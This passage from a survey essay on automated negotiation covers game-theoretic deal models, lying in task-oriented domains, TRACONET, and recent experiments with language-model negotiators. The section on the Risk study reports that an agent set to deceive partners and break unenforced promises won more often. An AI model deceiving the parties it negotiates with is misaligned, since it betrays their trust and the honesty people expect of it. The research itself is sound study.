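| Row agent: A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Row agent: B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

The row agent does better with A whatever the column agent does. The row agent only has to assume that its own choice does not affect the column agent's to conclude this. The column agent's problem is harder, because it prefers B if the row agent plays A, and A if the row agent plays B. If it also assumes that the row agent is rational, it can predict A and choose B. Each agent then gets 2.

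In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row agent's kind of reasoning leads to mutual defection, so Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein needed a stronger assumption. Durfee's survey of the field, *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (1992), explains that an agent that assumes the others are just like itself can conclude that they will all make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, it then only has to compare mutual cooperation, worth 3, with mutual defection, worth 1. *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), a version of this work, accordingly extends the idea of rationality from single actions to whole decision procedures.

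But programs from rival firms have no obvious reason to believe that they are alike. Likeness also doesn't help when the agents ought to do different things, as when two jobs need doing and it makes no difference which agent does which. The 1984 methods could not solve this case because they gave no reason to prefer one assignment over the other. Rosenschein and Genesereth pointed out that very little communication would be enough. The agents could identify themselves and follow a common rule, for instance that the agent whose name comes first takes the first job. The numbers that Ezaki and colleagues gave their language-model agents seem to have served the same purpose.

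### Offers, deals and the arbiter

In the model with communication, each agent announces a move and an offer group at the same moment. The offer group is the set of joint outcomes the agent is willing to accept. The deal is the overlap of all the offer groups, so with two agents it is *O*₁ ∩ *O*₂. If the overlap contains several outcomes, a fair arbiter chooses one and tells everybody. Each agent must then carry out its part. If there is no overlap, the agents make the moves they announced.

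An agent that would accept a payoff of 3 would also accept a payoff of 4. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore require a rational offer group to include every outcome that is at least as good for the agent as the worst one in it. This reduces an offer to a floor, the lowest payoff that the agent will take. They call an offer irrational if it is bound to do worse than some other offer, and they prove several results about what a rational agent can offer:

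- An agent can always safely offer its own best outcome (Theorem 1). If the others offer it too, the agent gets its highest payoff, and if they don't, the offer changes nothing.
- An agent can leave out any other outcome that pays no more than it could get without a deal (Theorem 2).
- If one outcome is worse than another for every agent, a rational agent dealing with rational partners can leave the worse one out (Theorem 5).

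Theorem 2 holds only if the agent can assume the others have fixed their offers in advance. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine a perverse partner that accepts the agent's best outcome only when the agent also offers a bad one. Against such a partner, leaving out the bad outcome would be a mistake.

This model solves the problem of the two jobs. Both agents offer both good assignments, and the arbiter picks one of them.

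### The Prisoner's Dilemma, step by step

Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that two agents will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each assumes that the other's offers are rational and fixed in advance, and each knows that the other assumes this. The proof for agents A and B, using the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is as follows.

1. A offers the outcome in which it defects and B cooperates. This is A's best outcome, worth 5, and by Theorem 1 the offer can do no harm.
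2. A does not offer the outcome in which it cooperates and B defects. That would pay A nothing, and A can get at least 1 without a deal by defecting (Theorem 2).
3. A can also leave out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both agents (Theorem 5).
4. B reasons about its own worst outcome as A did in step 2. B therefore won't offer the outcome in which A defects and B cooperates, so A cannot get its best outcome by agreement.
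5. If A offered nothing else, there would be no deal, both agents would defect, and A would get 1. If A adds mutual cooperation to its offer, it gets 3 if B offers it as well, and otherwise still gets 1. So A offers mutual cooperation too.
6. B reaches the same conclusion and offers mutual cooperation together with its own best outcome. The two offer groups have only mutual cooperation in common, so that is the deal.

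Step 4 goes slightly further than Theorem 2, which proves that B can safely leave its worst outcome out of its offer but not that it will. Still, B would be foolish to include that outcome, because it is A's favourite and A is sure to offer it.

Rosenschein and Genesereth concluded that with communication "there is no dilemma", but this result also depends on their model not allowing agents to break a deal. Otherwise, each agent could still raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting after the deal was made.

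### Chicken and the hard bargainer

The theorems rule out fewer outcomes in Chicken. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version, each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 5. A crash is worst for both. To predict a deal, Rosenschein and Genesereth also assume that the agents are similar bargainers, meaning that both set the same floor.

| Floor for both drivers | Outcomes in the overlap | Payoff to each driver |
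|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | No deal |
| 3 | Both swerve | 3 |
| 2 | Both swerve, or either one swerves alone | 2, 3 or 5 |

A floor of 3 guarantees a payoff of 3, while a floor of 2 could bring 2, 3 or 5, so the original definitions do not settle which is better. Rosenschein and Genesereth settle it by having the arbiter choose among the three outcomes with equal odds, which makes the lower floor worth (2 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 3.33. In this game, agents who accept the chance of a worse result therefore do better on average. With the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 used earlier for Chicken, the lottery would be worth only about 2.67, and the drivers would do better to insist on 3.

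Suppose driver A expects B to accept anything worth at least 2. A can offer only the outcome in which B swerves alone. That is the only outcome in the overlap, so A gets 5 for certain and B gets 2. If B reasons in the same way, the drivers have no deal and may crash. Rosenschein and Genesereth acknowledged this danger and compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Making deals binding doesn't remove it, because agents can still demand too much before they agree.

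Rosenschein and Genesereth's remedy was to let agents offer a package that the other side has to match exactly. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents can offer a fair lottery over the two meetings, worth 1.5 to each, and refuse to offer either meeting separately. But if one agent commits to its favourite meeting, the other still has to choose between a payoff of 1 and nothing. Only the assumption of similar bargainers rules this out, and that assumption is a poor guide to real opponents, some of whom may be tougher than others. It also requires comparing one agent's payoffs with another's, which they admit utility theory does not ordinarily allow.

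### What the designer still supplies

The main objection to the model is that it still assumes much of its cooperation. Rosenschein and Genesereth no longer assume that agents are benevolent, but their rules assume that deals will be enforced. They do not explain who compels an agent to keep a deal or what resources that would take. Their own military examples make enforcement look difficult, since no court has authority over two allied armies and an enemy vehicle that has promised not to fight can still shoot.

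The arbiter also needs explaining, because both drivers in Chicken must trust it to choose with equal odds. An arbiter that always favoured driver A would turn a lottery worth 3.33 to each into 5 for A and 2 for B. The agents also know one another's payoffs. Two automated secretaries would not know these at the start, and each might gain by exaggerating how much its owner dislikes early meetings.

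The assumptions about reasoning are harder to judge. Rosenschein and Genesereth set out not to assume that other agents are rational. Theorem 1 doesn't need that assumption, but the Prisoner's Dilemma result does, and it also requires the agents to know that they share it. They did at least state where they used each assumption, and they complained that game theorists were less careful. As an example, they cited a well-known catalogue of two-player games by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, who had justified choosing the outcome that is best for both players as "dictated by common sense".

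I think the objection is correct, but designing cooperation into the rules instead of the agents is still a considerable improvement.

A designer who relies on benevolence has to control what every agent wants. If agents can make binding deals, the designer only has to control the environment where they interact. The agents' owners might accept common rules even if they would never accept a common goal.

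### Deals that nobody enforces

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested what rivals do when they can make deals but do not have to keep them. They used a simplified version of the board game *Risk*, with four players on a map of 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two troops on a rival's territory to help that rival. Since only one player can win, the four cannot all gain by cooperating, but two of them can improve their chances at the expense of the others.

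Players promised, for example, to send troops or not to attack. The game didn't penalize broken promises, so the only deterrent was how the other players might react. In 82 games, one person played against three language-model agents. O'Neill and colleagues then ran games with only AI players from the same starting positions. A language model extracted the agreements from the conversations, and a program checked them against later moves.

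Agents running on a mixture of six models kept 70.2% of their agreements and people kept 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. In further games from 162 starting positions, O'Neill and colleagues changed one agent's instructions or options and left its opponents unchanged.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Agreements kept |
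|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | – |
| Keeps to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Bargains harder | 30.9% | 63.9% |
| Deceives when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

All the differences in games won are statistically significant except the lower win rate with a single partner. Unenforced deals clearly helped, since an agent that could not negotiate won only about half as often. Yet agents won more when they deceived their partners and kept fewer promises. The hard bargainer also did well. It reached a deal in 95% of its negotiations because the other agents, like the driver who accepts anything worth at least 2, nearly always agreed to something. O'Neill and colleagues did not test what happens when all four players bargain this hard.

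The share of agreements kept probably overstates how much promises restrained the agents, because some may have promised not to attack when they had no plans to. It also doesn't show that the agents kept their word out of self-interest. O'Neill and colleagues note a tension between a model's training as a helpful assistant and the demands of competition, so some of the cooperation may have been designed in. They suggest that future work add penalties for broken deals, such as the loss of troops. Without a comparison of games with and without such penalties, it's hard to say how much Rosenschein and Genesereth's compulsion would add.

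### Two meanings of benevolence

The term "benevolent agent" caught on, but researchers used it to mean different things. Mohamed and Huhns recount in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* that Rosenschein and Genesereth meant agents with common or non-conflicting goals, while Castelfranchi, Jennings, Wooldridge and others meant agents that accept every request for help.

An agent can fit either definition without fitting the other. Georgeff's agents have compatible goals but no habit of helping. An automated secretary that grants every request for a meeting helps everyone who asks, even when the meetings ruin its owner's week. To make goals compatible, a designer has to control every agent's goals. Making one agent accept every request is easier, but any rival can then exploit it by asking.

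Both definitions met objections. Durfee and colleagues argued in 1987 that agents with a shared goal are really selfish, because each acts only on its own interpretation of that goal. D'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge argued that an agent that always tries to do what others ask is not autonomous. They considered benevolence a reasonable assumption for many systems that solve a single problem, but not for most others.

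Mohamed and Huhns answered the point about autonomy by redefining benevolence. In their definition, a benevolent agent helps voluntarily for the good of its group, without expecting an immediate reward and without giving up its own goal. Their example is a driver who stops, unasked, to drag a mattress off the road. The driver loses time, but the traffic behind moves faster. A driver taking a heart-attack patient to hospital would go round the mattress. This definition preserves the agent's autonomy but doesn't explain why a self-interested owner would build an agent that stops.

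### Are shared goals contrived?

Durfee reported in the survey that by 1992 some researchers regarded shared goals as "artificial and contrived". In their view, nobody can instil common goals in autonomous agents, which must come to cooperate through selfishness. Durfee also gave the other side's reply, that the agents are themselves artificial, so their builders can give them common goals. That reply does not help with the vehicles of two armies, because neither army can write the other's code.

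Durfee added that even adversaries often have a goal in common, as when two sports teams both want a fair match. Each team still wants to win, however. The survey has a more useful example of a car company, where specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing may all want to make a good, profitable car but disagree about how, because each has different knowledge and preferences. They have to negotiate and compromise even though they work for the same firm.

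### Distributed problem solving and multi-agent systems

Researchers kept the name "distributed problem solving" for work on agents with a common task, and used "multi-agent systems" for the newer work on self-interested agents. The second term soon came to mean almost any collection of interacting programs, as it usually does today. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein tried to recover the distinction and considered three ways of drawing it.

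Distributed problem solving can be treated as the special case of multi-agent systems in which the agents are benevolent, have common goals or come from a single designer. Durfee and Rosenschein found no clear dividing line between this case and the rest. Negotiators for a union and an employer both want a contract but rank the possible contracts very differently, so it is unclear whether they share a goal. Watching the agents would not settle the question either, because agents with a common goal can distract one another and work at cross purposes.

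The two fields can also be seen as stages of one job. Researchers in multi-agent systems study what would lead self-interested agents to tell the truth, follow a protocol and keep their promises. Researchers in distributed problem solving assume this behaviour and study how to get a good result from it. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee later drew a similar distinction between coherence, the agents' wish to work together, and competence at doing so. By this standard, *Deals Among Rational Agents* belongs partly to each field, because it explains why self-interested agents would agree to a deal but assumes that they will keep it.

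Durfee and Rosenschein's remaining proposal was to classify research questions rather than systems. A researcher in distributed problem solving keeps the agents fixed and varies their environment, while a researcher in multi-agent systems asks what happens when the agents vary. Durfee and Rosenschein compared two methods for combining agents' separate plans into a joint one. The developers of partial global planning asked how well their method coped with delayed messages and broken networks. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein, working on a similar task, ignored such failures and asked whether their method would still work if some agents were insincere.

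## Two postmen who bargain over deliveries

Under the 1985 rules, each agent made a single offer and knew the other's payoffs. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) let two agents make a series of offers and asked whether an agent could gain by lying about the work it had to do.

The agents are two postmen, each with a bag of letters to deliver on foot, who must start and finish at the same post office. Each wants to walk as short a distance as possible, however many letters he carries. They may exchange letters before they set out. Neither cares whether the other's letters arrive, but if both have letters for the same address, one can take them all and save the other a trip.

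The cost of a set of letters is the length of the shortest round trip that delivers them all. A deal divides all the letters between the two postmen. An agent's payoff, or utility, is the walking that the deal saves it:

utility = cost of its own letters − cost of the letters it delivers under the deal

If they don't agree, each postman delivers its own letters and saves nothing, so the disagreement outcome is worth 0 to both. The deals worth discussing are those that are Pareto-efficient and leave neither postman worse off than it would be alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call these deals the negotiation set.

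In one example, postmen A and B each have letters for the same two addresses, which lie in opposite directions from the post office. The round trip is 4 units to the far address and 2 to the near one. Working alone, each postman would walk 6 units. The negotiation set contains four deals.

| Deal | A saves | B saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B delivers everything | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes the near address, B the far one | 4 | 2 | 8 |
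| A takes the far address, B the near one | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A delivers everything | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All four save 6 units in total, so the postmen disagree only about who should save how much.

### Bargaining by concession

In each round, both postmen simultaneously propose a deal from the negotiation set. After the first round, a postman may only repeat its last offer or concede. If neither concedes, the talks end and each delivers its own letters. They agree when one postman's offer gives the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both offers do this, the one with the larger product of the two postmen's savings is chosen, and a coin toss decides a tie.

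These rules do not determine who should concede. For that, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent compares two losses:

risk = what it loses by accepting the other's offer ÷ what it loses if the talks fail

An agent with a high ratio would lose nearly as much by accepting the other's offer as by having no deal, so it has little reason to concede. The agent with the lower ratio concedes, and if the ratios are equal, both do. A conceding agent gives up only enough that the other must make the next concession.

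With the savings in the table, the talks go as follows.

1. Each postman proposes that the other deliver everything. Accepting would cost each its whole saving of 6, which is also what it would lose if the talks failed. Both ratios are 1, so both concede.
2. Each proposes to take the near address and leave the far one to the other. Accepting would now reduce an agent's saving from 4 to 2, while failure would reduce it to 0. Both ratios are ½, so both concede again.
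3. Each offers to take the far address. Both offers now give the other postman more than it asks for, and their products are equal, so the postmen toss a coin. Each saves 3 on average.

Suppose instead that only A had conceded after the first round. A would be asking for a saving of 4 and offering B 2, while B was still asking for 6 and offering A nothing. A's ratio would be 4/4, or 1, and B's would be (6 − 2)/6, or ⅔, so B would have to concede.

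Zeuthen's rule favours deals with a large product, although no agent tries to maximise it. Let A's offer be worth *a* to A and *b* to B, and let B's offer be worth *a*′ and *b*′. A's ratio is (*a* − *a*′)/*a*, or 1 − *a*′/*a*, and B's is 1 − *b*/*b*′. A has the lower ratio when *a*′/*a* is larger than *b*/*b*′, or equivalently when *a*′*b*′ is larger than *ab*. The agent whose offer has the smaller product therefore gives way. John Harsanyi proved that two agents who follow the rule end up with the deal whose product is largest.

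John Nash had reached the same solution by listing conditions that a fair agreement should satisfy. Among them were that neither side does worse than without a deal, that equal positions bring equal results, and that the units of an agent's payoffs don't matter. The product meets the last condition because multiplying A's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the highest product. Kalai and Kalai's division into a team game and a zero-sum game does not meet this condition.

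The procedure has a flaw in its last round. If B is sure that A will concede in the third round, B does better by repeating its second offer, which saves it 4 for certain instead of 3 on average. If both reason this way, they get nothing. The last round is a game of Chicken, so Zeuthen's rule is not an equilibrium.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein first repaired it by having agents decide at random whether to concede in the last round. With the savings above, each would concede two times in three, the talks would fail one time in nine, and the average saving would drop to about 2.67. The repair does worse in their simplest example, where each postman has one letter for the same address. Conceding there saves a postman nothing, so the calculated chance of conceding is zero and both make the trip.

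Their better remedy was to let agents propose lotteries. A mixed deal consists of a division of the letters and the odds that decide which agent takes which part. A deal without a lottery is a pure deal. With mixed deals, the postmen can propose the coin toss, which has a product of 9 and gives neither a reason to hold out, and Zeuthen's rule becomes an equilibrium. In an all-or-nothing deal, which is a kind of mixed deal, one agent delivers every letter and the other delivers none, and the odds determine how much each saves on average. Such a deal can always match the best product that any other mixed deal achieves.

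### Hidden letters and invented ones

So far, we have assumed that each postman knows which letters the other is carrying. If they don't know, the obvious solution is for both to declare their letters and then bargain as if the declarations were true. But a postman might then profit from a false declaration.

*A hidden letter.* The post office and seven addresses lie on a ring of eight roads, each 1 unit long. Postman A has a letter for the first address clockwise from the post office and another for the third address counterclockwise. Postman B has a letter for the address opposite the post office. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 units, but a single trip round the ring would deliver all three letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each saves 4 units on average.

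Now A hides the letter for the nearby address. Its declared distance falls to 6, so it can plausibly refuse to walk the whole ring. B has to walk 8 anyway, and the only efficient pure deal is for B to take A's other letter along. A then delivers the hidden letter itself, walking 2 and saving 6, while B saves nothing. B has no way to discover the lie during the talks.

With an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie backfires. On the declared costs, each agent should save 3, so A has to walk the ring with probability ⅜. But whenever B walks it, A still has to make its own trip of 2 to deliver the hidden letter. A's expected cost is ⅜ × 8 + ⅝ × 2, or 4¼, so it really saves 3¾, slightly less than the 4 it would save by being honest.

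In the town with two addresses, A can invent a phantom letter for a remote address beyond the near one. The round trip there is 8 units, more than B would walk without a deal, so no pure deal can send B. A therefore appears to have to go, and it agrees to deliver the near letters on the way while B delivers the far ones. A actually turns back at the near address. It walks 2 units and saves 4, compared with an average saving of 3 if it had been honest, and B's saving falls to 2. If a lottery decides who goes, B might draw the remote delivery and ask for the letter, which would expose the lie. If the fine for lying is large enough, A does better to be honest.

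A decoy is a false task that a lying agent can make real on demand, for instance by quickly writing a letter. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, give an example in which A would walk a distance of 6 alone, B would walk 4, and one trip of 7 would serve both. The joint saving is 3, so each agent gets 1.5 if both are honest. A then adds a decoy letter for an address it already passes on its own round. The distance A declares for walking alone stays at 6, but the joint trip needs a detour and appears to be 9 long. The apparent joint saving falls to 1, or 0.5 each.

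The agents settle on a lottery in which A makes the whole trip with probability 11/18, down from 9/14 without the decoy. If the lottery picks A, A skips the decoy and walks 7. If it picks B, B has to carry the decoy to its address. A's real expected saving rises to 1.72, while B's falls to 0.5. An agent doesn't need to know any of the other's letters to do this. If it knows that its own round is longer than the other's, it can construct a decoy that may help it and can never hurt it.

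### Which rules remove the gain from lying

The 1996 article treats the postmen as one case of a task-oriented domain. In such a domain, each agent has a list of tasks that it could do alone at a known cost, and other agents can take tasks over but never get in the way. Parents who share the school run are in the same position, as are programs that query a common database. Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how costs combine when one agent takes on more tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes, each of which includes the next:

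- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen qualify because a postman can always make one round and then the other. They would not qualify if they didn't have to return. With two addresses 1 unit from the post office on opposite sides, each delivery would cost 1, but the two together would cost 3.
- In a concave domain, an extra task never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. Database queries qualify, and so do postmen on a map without loops.
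- In a modular domain, two sets of tasks save money only where they overlap: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). An example is sending faxes, where the only cost is one connection to each destination.

The decoy worked because the map was not concave. The extra address added nothing to A's own round but added 2 to the joint trip. The table lists the lies that can still benefit the liar under each combination of domain and deal, when agents bargain towards the largest product.

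| Domain | Pure deals | Any mixed deal | All-or-nothing deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive, not concave | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, decoy | Decoy |
| Concave, not modular | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden | None |
| Modular | Hidden | Hidden | None |

In the first row, a postman can gain by claiming phantom letters unless the fine for discovered lies is large enough. The other blank cells in the table don't depend on fines.

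In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that mixed deals of any kind would make safe lies useless. Their later article contains a counterexample in which all the roads lead straight out from the post office. Honest agents save 4 each, but an agent that hides one letter can reach a mixed deal that saves it 4.5. If the rules allow only all-or-nothing deals, the same lie saves it about 3.83.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting. This one achieves honesty by limiting the kinds of deal the agents can make. The limit has a drawback outside the model, because one postman does the whole round while the other does nothing, and the letters may arrive later than if both had gone out. An owner who cares about speed, or who dislikes gambling, might prefer to divide the work even if that sometimes rewards a liar.

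### Agents that want different end states

Postmen never obstruct one another, but the agents in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* can, because their actions have side effects. Each agent wants the world to end up in one of a set of acceptable states. For example, a husband and wife with one car may both want to get to work. Either could drive if there were no one else to consider, but together they need a plan in which one drops the other off or someone calls a taxi. Side effects can also help. If the wife takes the car to a baseball game, the husband gets the empty garage he wanted for carpentry.

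The article illustrates the possible situations with two robots that move blocks between numbered slots on a table. Each pick-up or put-down counts as one unit of work. A white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2.

| Situation | First agent wants | Second agent wants | Cost alone | Cost of satisfying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 each | 4 in total |
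| Compromise | White in slot 2, off the table | Black in slot 1, off the table | 2 each | 8 in total |
| Conflict | White on black, in slot 2 | Black on white, in slot 1 | 2 each | Impossible |

In the cooperative situation, each agent is better off with the other there, because together they can lift both blocks at once and swap them. In the compromise situation, each would be better off alone, but a joint plan is still better than leaving everything as it is. There can also be mixed cases, in which only one agent benefits from the other's presence.

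The compromise needs a new measure of payoff because neither agent saves any work compared with acting alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the worth of a goal, meaning the most work an agent would do to achieve it. Suppose the goal is worth 3 to the first agent and 6 to the second. The joint plan has one role that takes 2 units of work and another that takes 6, so the combined worth exceeds the total work by 1 unit. The product rule gives each agent half of this surplus, through a lottery in which the first agent takes the easier role seven times in eight. On average, the first agent does 2.5 units of work and the second does 5.5, because the second values the goal more. Each agent therefore has a reason to understate the goal's worth to it.

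Conflict in this sense is milder than the pure conflict between Holmes and Moriarty. Both agents may prefer tossing a coin for the final state to leaving the world unchanged, and they can even work together before the toss. In one example, both agents want two stacked blocks to change places, but they disagree about where a third block should go. Each goal is worth 12 and would cost 10 to achieve alone. An immediate toss is worth ½ × (12 − 10), or 1, to each agent. If they first swap the stacked blocks together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner of the toss needs only 2 more to finish. The expected payoff is then ½ × (12 − 2) − 2, or 3. (The article prints 4, which leaves out what the loser has already spent on the swap.)

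Lies about how much a goal is worth to an agent are harder to prevent than lies about letters. When two cars meet at a junction, their lanes show where each is going, but not how urgent either trip is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a strict and a tolerant mechanism for using the worth that agents declare. The strict one was more stable but less efficient.

### Who can impose the rules

The designer of a contract net decided what every node wanted, whereas Zlotkin and Rosenschein's designer decides only which offers agents may make, which deals are valid and what happens when the talks fail. They describe a meeting of representatives from companies, such as the telephone companies AT&T and MCI, that will have their computers negotiate over sharing message traffic. Researchers show the representatives several mechanisms and the proven properties of each. The companies choose one, and each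 then builds its own agents.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept that nobody can compel a company to program its agent in a particular way. Compulsion is unnecessary if the recommended strategy is an equilibrium, because a company that expects the others to use that strategy gains nothing by using a different one. This improves on assuming that agents are benevolent, but it applies only to agents that already follow the rules.

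The companies still have to choose the rules, and they may want different ones. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mention that one mechanism might give the best total result but leave some agent very badly off, while another might narrow the gap between agents but give a slightly lower total. A company that expects to be left badly off will prefer the second. The companies' meeting to choose the rules is then a partial conflict too, of the kind that Stastny and colleagues call a bargaining problem, and they have no protocol for settling it. A company can also stay away from the meeting if it expects to do better that way.

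Somebody also has to enforce the rules. The model assumes that deals are binding, as the 1985 work did, and its defence against phantom letters requires a body that can collect fines. A government could enforce both, or the companies could sign a contract that courts would uphold.

The owner of a marketplace is in a stronger position because it can refuse entry to anyone who won't use its procedure. In eBay's Best Offer system, for example, buyers and sellers take turns making offers, and researchers have studied more than 25 million of these negotiations. The owner can decide what form an offer takes and when it becomes binding, but it can't control what the traders want or how hard they bargain.

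### Fifteen thousand sales between language models

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the rules are fixed in this way. They built a simulated market in which language models haggled over real listings from Craigslist and Amazon. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns bargaining for up to ten rounds.

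The models could send messages, make offers or walk away from the negotiation. A deal required a formal offer from one side and a formal acceptance from the other. The simulator then carried out the deal, so neither agent could break it. All the models received the same advice, which included opening with an ambitious price and conceding gradually.

Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 400 items, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a good deal was possible. For the other 200, it was below, so the right result was no deal.

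This problem is harder than the postmen's because neither side knows whether a good deal exists. The postmen can both see the map that determines their costs, and they always have some deal that is no worse than walking alone. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in trade of this kind, no mechanism can generally secure every worthwhile sale while also making honesty each side's best strategy, leaving nobody worse off and needing no outside money. Nobody could therefore have given the five models a rule as reassuring as the all-or-nothing deal.

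OpenAI's o3 was the most successful model. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price on average and came down over several rounds. It took the largest share of the gains and closed the highest percentage of possible deals (98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller). Bergemann and colleagues point out that this contradicts the naive expectation that a tough bargainer gains more from each sale but loses some sales. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and did worst as a buyer, with 24.3% of the gains and the lowest rate of deals.

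Under Zeuthen's rule, an agent concedes when it has more to lose. Gemini's quick concessions did not depend on such a calculation, and they gave sellers a reason to wait for more. But with only five models, all from 2025, the effect of o3's high opening prices is hard to separate from that of its general ability. High openings might also work less well against opponents that use them too.

Results from a competition at MIT suggest the opposite. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran the agents against one another in a range of scenarios. According to MIT Sloan's account of more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents did better and aggressive ones ended in deadlock more often. The tasks may partly explain the difference. When two agents haggle over a single price, every dollar one gains is a dollar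 the other loses, so friendliness helps less than it does when they negotiate over several issues.

In the Yale simulation, agents almost always stayed within their own limits. They accepted a losing price in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a good deal existed, and sellers did so in up to 2.3% of those where none existed, depending on the model. Agents can make worse mistakes in looser settings. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose owner wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone.

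That agent was meant to pursue its owner's interests, but it wasn't very good at it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that an agent pursues its owner's goal because the owner programs it. A language model's behaviour also depends on the company that trained it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for the company's employees, and the choice of model affected their negotiating results more than the instructions did. *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote the instructions for buyer and seller agents, found however that results depended on who wrote the instructions at least as much as on the information or code the agents shared.

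A stronger model does not always serve its owner better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains and found that GPT-5.2, acting as the buyer, left the seller a surplus of $2,823, compared with $1,699 when the much weaker GPT-4o-mini was buying. GPT-4o-mini reached deals less reliably but kept more of the gains when it succeeded. GPT-5.2's deals were more even, but a firm paying for a buying agent might reasonably object to them.

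Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train better bargainers, using two versions of the open model Qwen3. Training on examples of negotiation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the number of deals but lost some of the increase in share. The reward in this second stage did not distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a bad price, so the models learned to close deals. The market rules stayed the same throughout, so the changes in the agents' behavior came from training alone.

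## Rival delivery companies using the contract net

*An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (Sandholm, 1993) describes TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different haulage companies trade deliveries automatically. These companies face a harder problem than Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen, who could each work out their shortest round exactly and had only one partner to bargain with. The time it takes to find the best routes for a fleet grows exponentially with the number of deliveries, and several other companies might be able to take on a given job.

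TRACONET uses the contract net's cycle of announcements, bids and awards. Smith's contract net had no formal rule for deciding what to announce, bid on or award, and its nodes chose partners by how well they suited the task. Companies need to know whether a trade is profitable, so Sandholm had TRACONET's agents choose partners purely on cost.

### The decision rule

Each centre has its own vehicles and is responsible for the deliveries from certain factories. The centres' areas overlap, so more than one centre can often handle a delivery. A centre's agent first plans routes for all its deliveries. This plan is its disagreement outcome, since the centre can always carry it out without trading. The agent then looks for trades using marginal cost, the change in the centre's total cost when it takes on or gives up a delivery.

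1. The agent picks one of its deliveries that ends in another centre's area and estimates how much it would save by giving it up. It announces the delivery to the centres in that area, with this saving as its maximum price.
2. An agent that receives the announcement works out how much the delivery would add to its own costs. If the answer is below the maximum price, it bids that amount. Otherwise it stays silent.
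3. After a fixed time, the first agent (the manager) gives the job to the lowest bidder, provided that the trade still pays. It tells the others that they have lost, which frees them from their bids.

Suppose that giving up a job saves the manager 100 and taking it on costs the contractor 60. In Sandholm's experiment the price was halfway between the manager's maximum and the contractor's bid, so it would be 80 here, and each side would gain 20. Total transport costs would fall by 40, although neither company was trying to reduce the other's costs.

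Centres that trade one delivery at a time can miss good deals. If a centre has two deliveries for the same remote town, giving up only one saves very little, because a lorry still has to go there for the other, but giving up both saves the whole trip. Some versions of TRACONET therefore used rules of thumb to group neighbouring deliveries and announce them as a single job.

### A week of Finnish deliveries

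Sandholm tested the system with a week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Each agent ran on its own workstation and went through its cycle of bidding, awarding and announcing 100 to 200 times in half an hour. The trades reduced transport costs considerably, in a reasonable time for such a large problem, without a central program to plan everybody's routes.

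This is good evidence that companies can gain from trading deliveries at prices based on true costs, but much weaker evidence about how rivals would behave, because all the agents followed the same honest rules. Some of the savings may also have come from trades between centres of the same company, which had no conflict of interest.

### Bids that turn into losses

TRACONET keeps Smith's rule that bids are binding, although a manager can reject every bid. The rule is risky for bidders because a centre usually has several bids pending, and the cost of one job depends on which others it wins.

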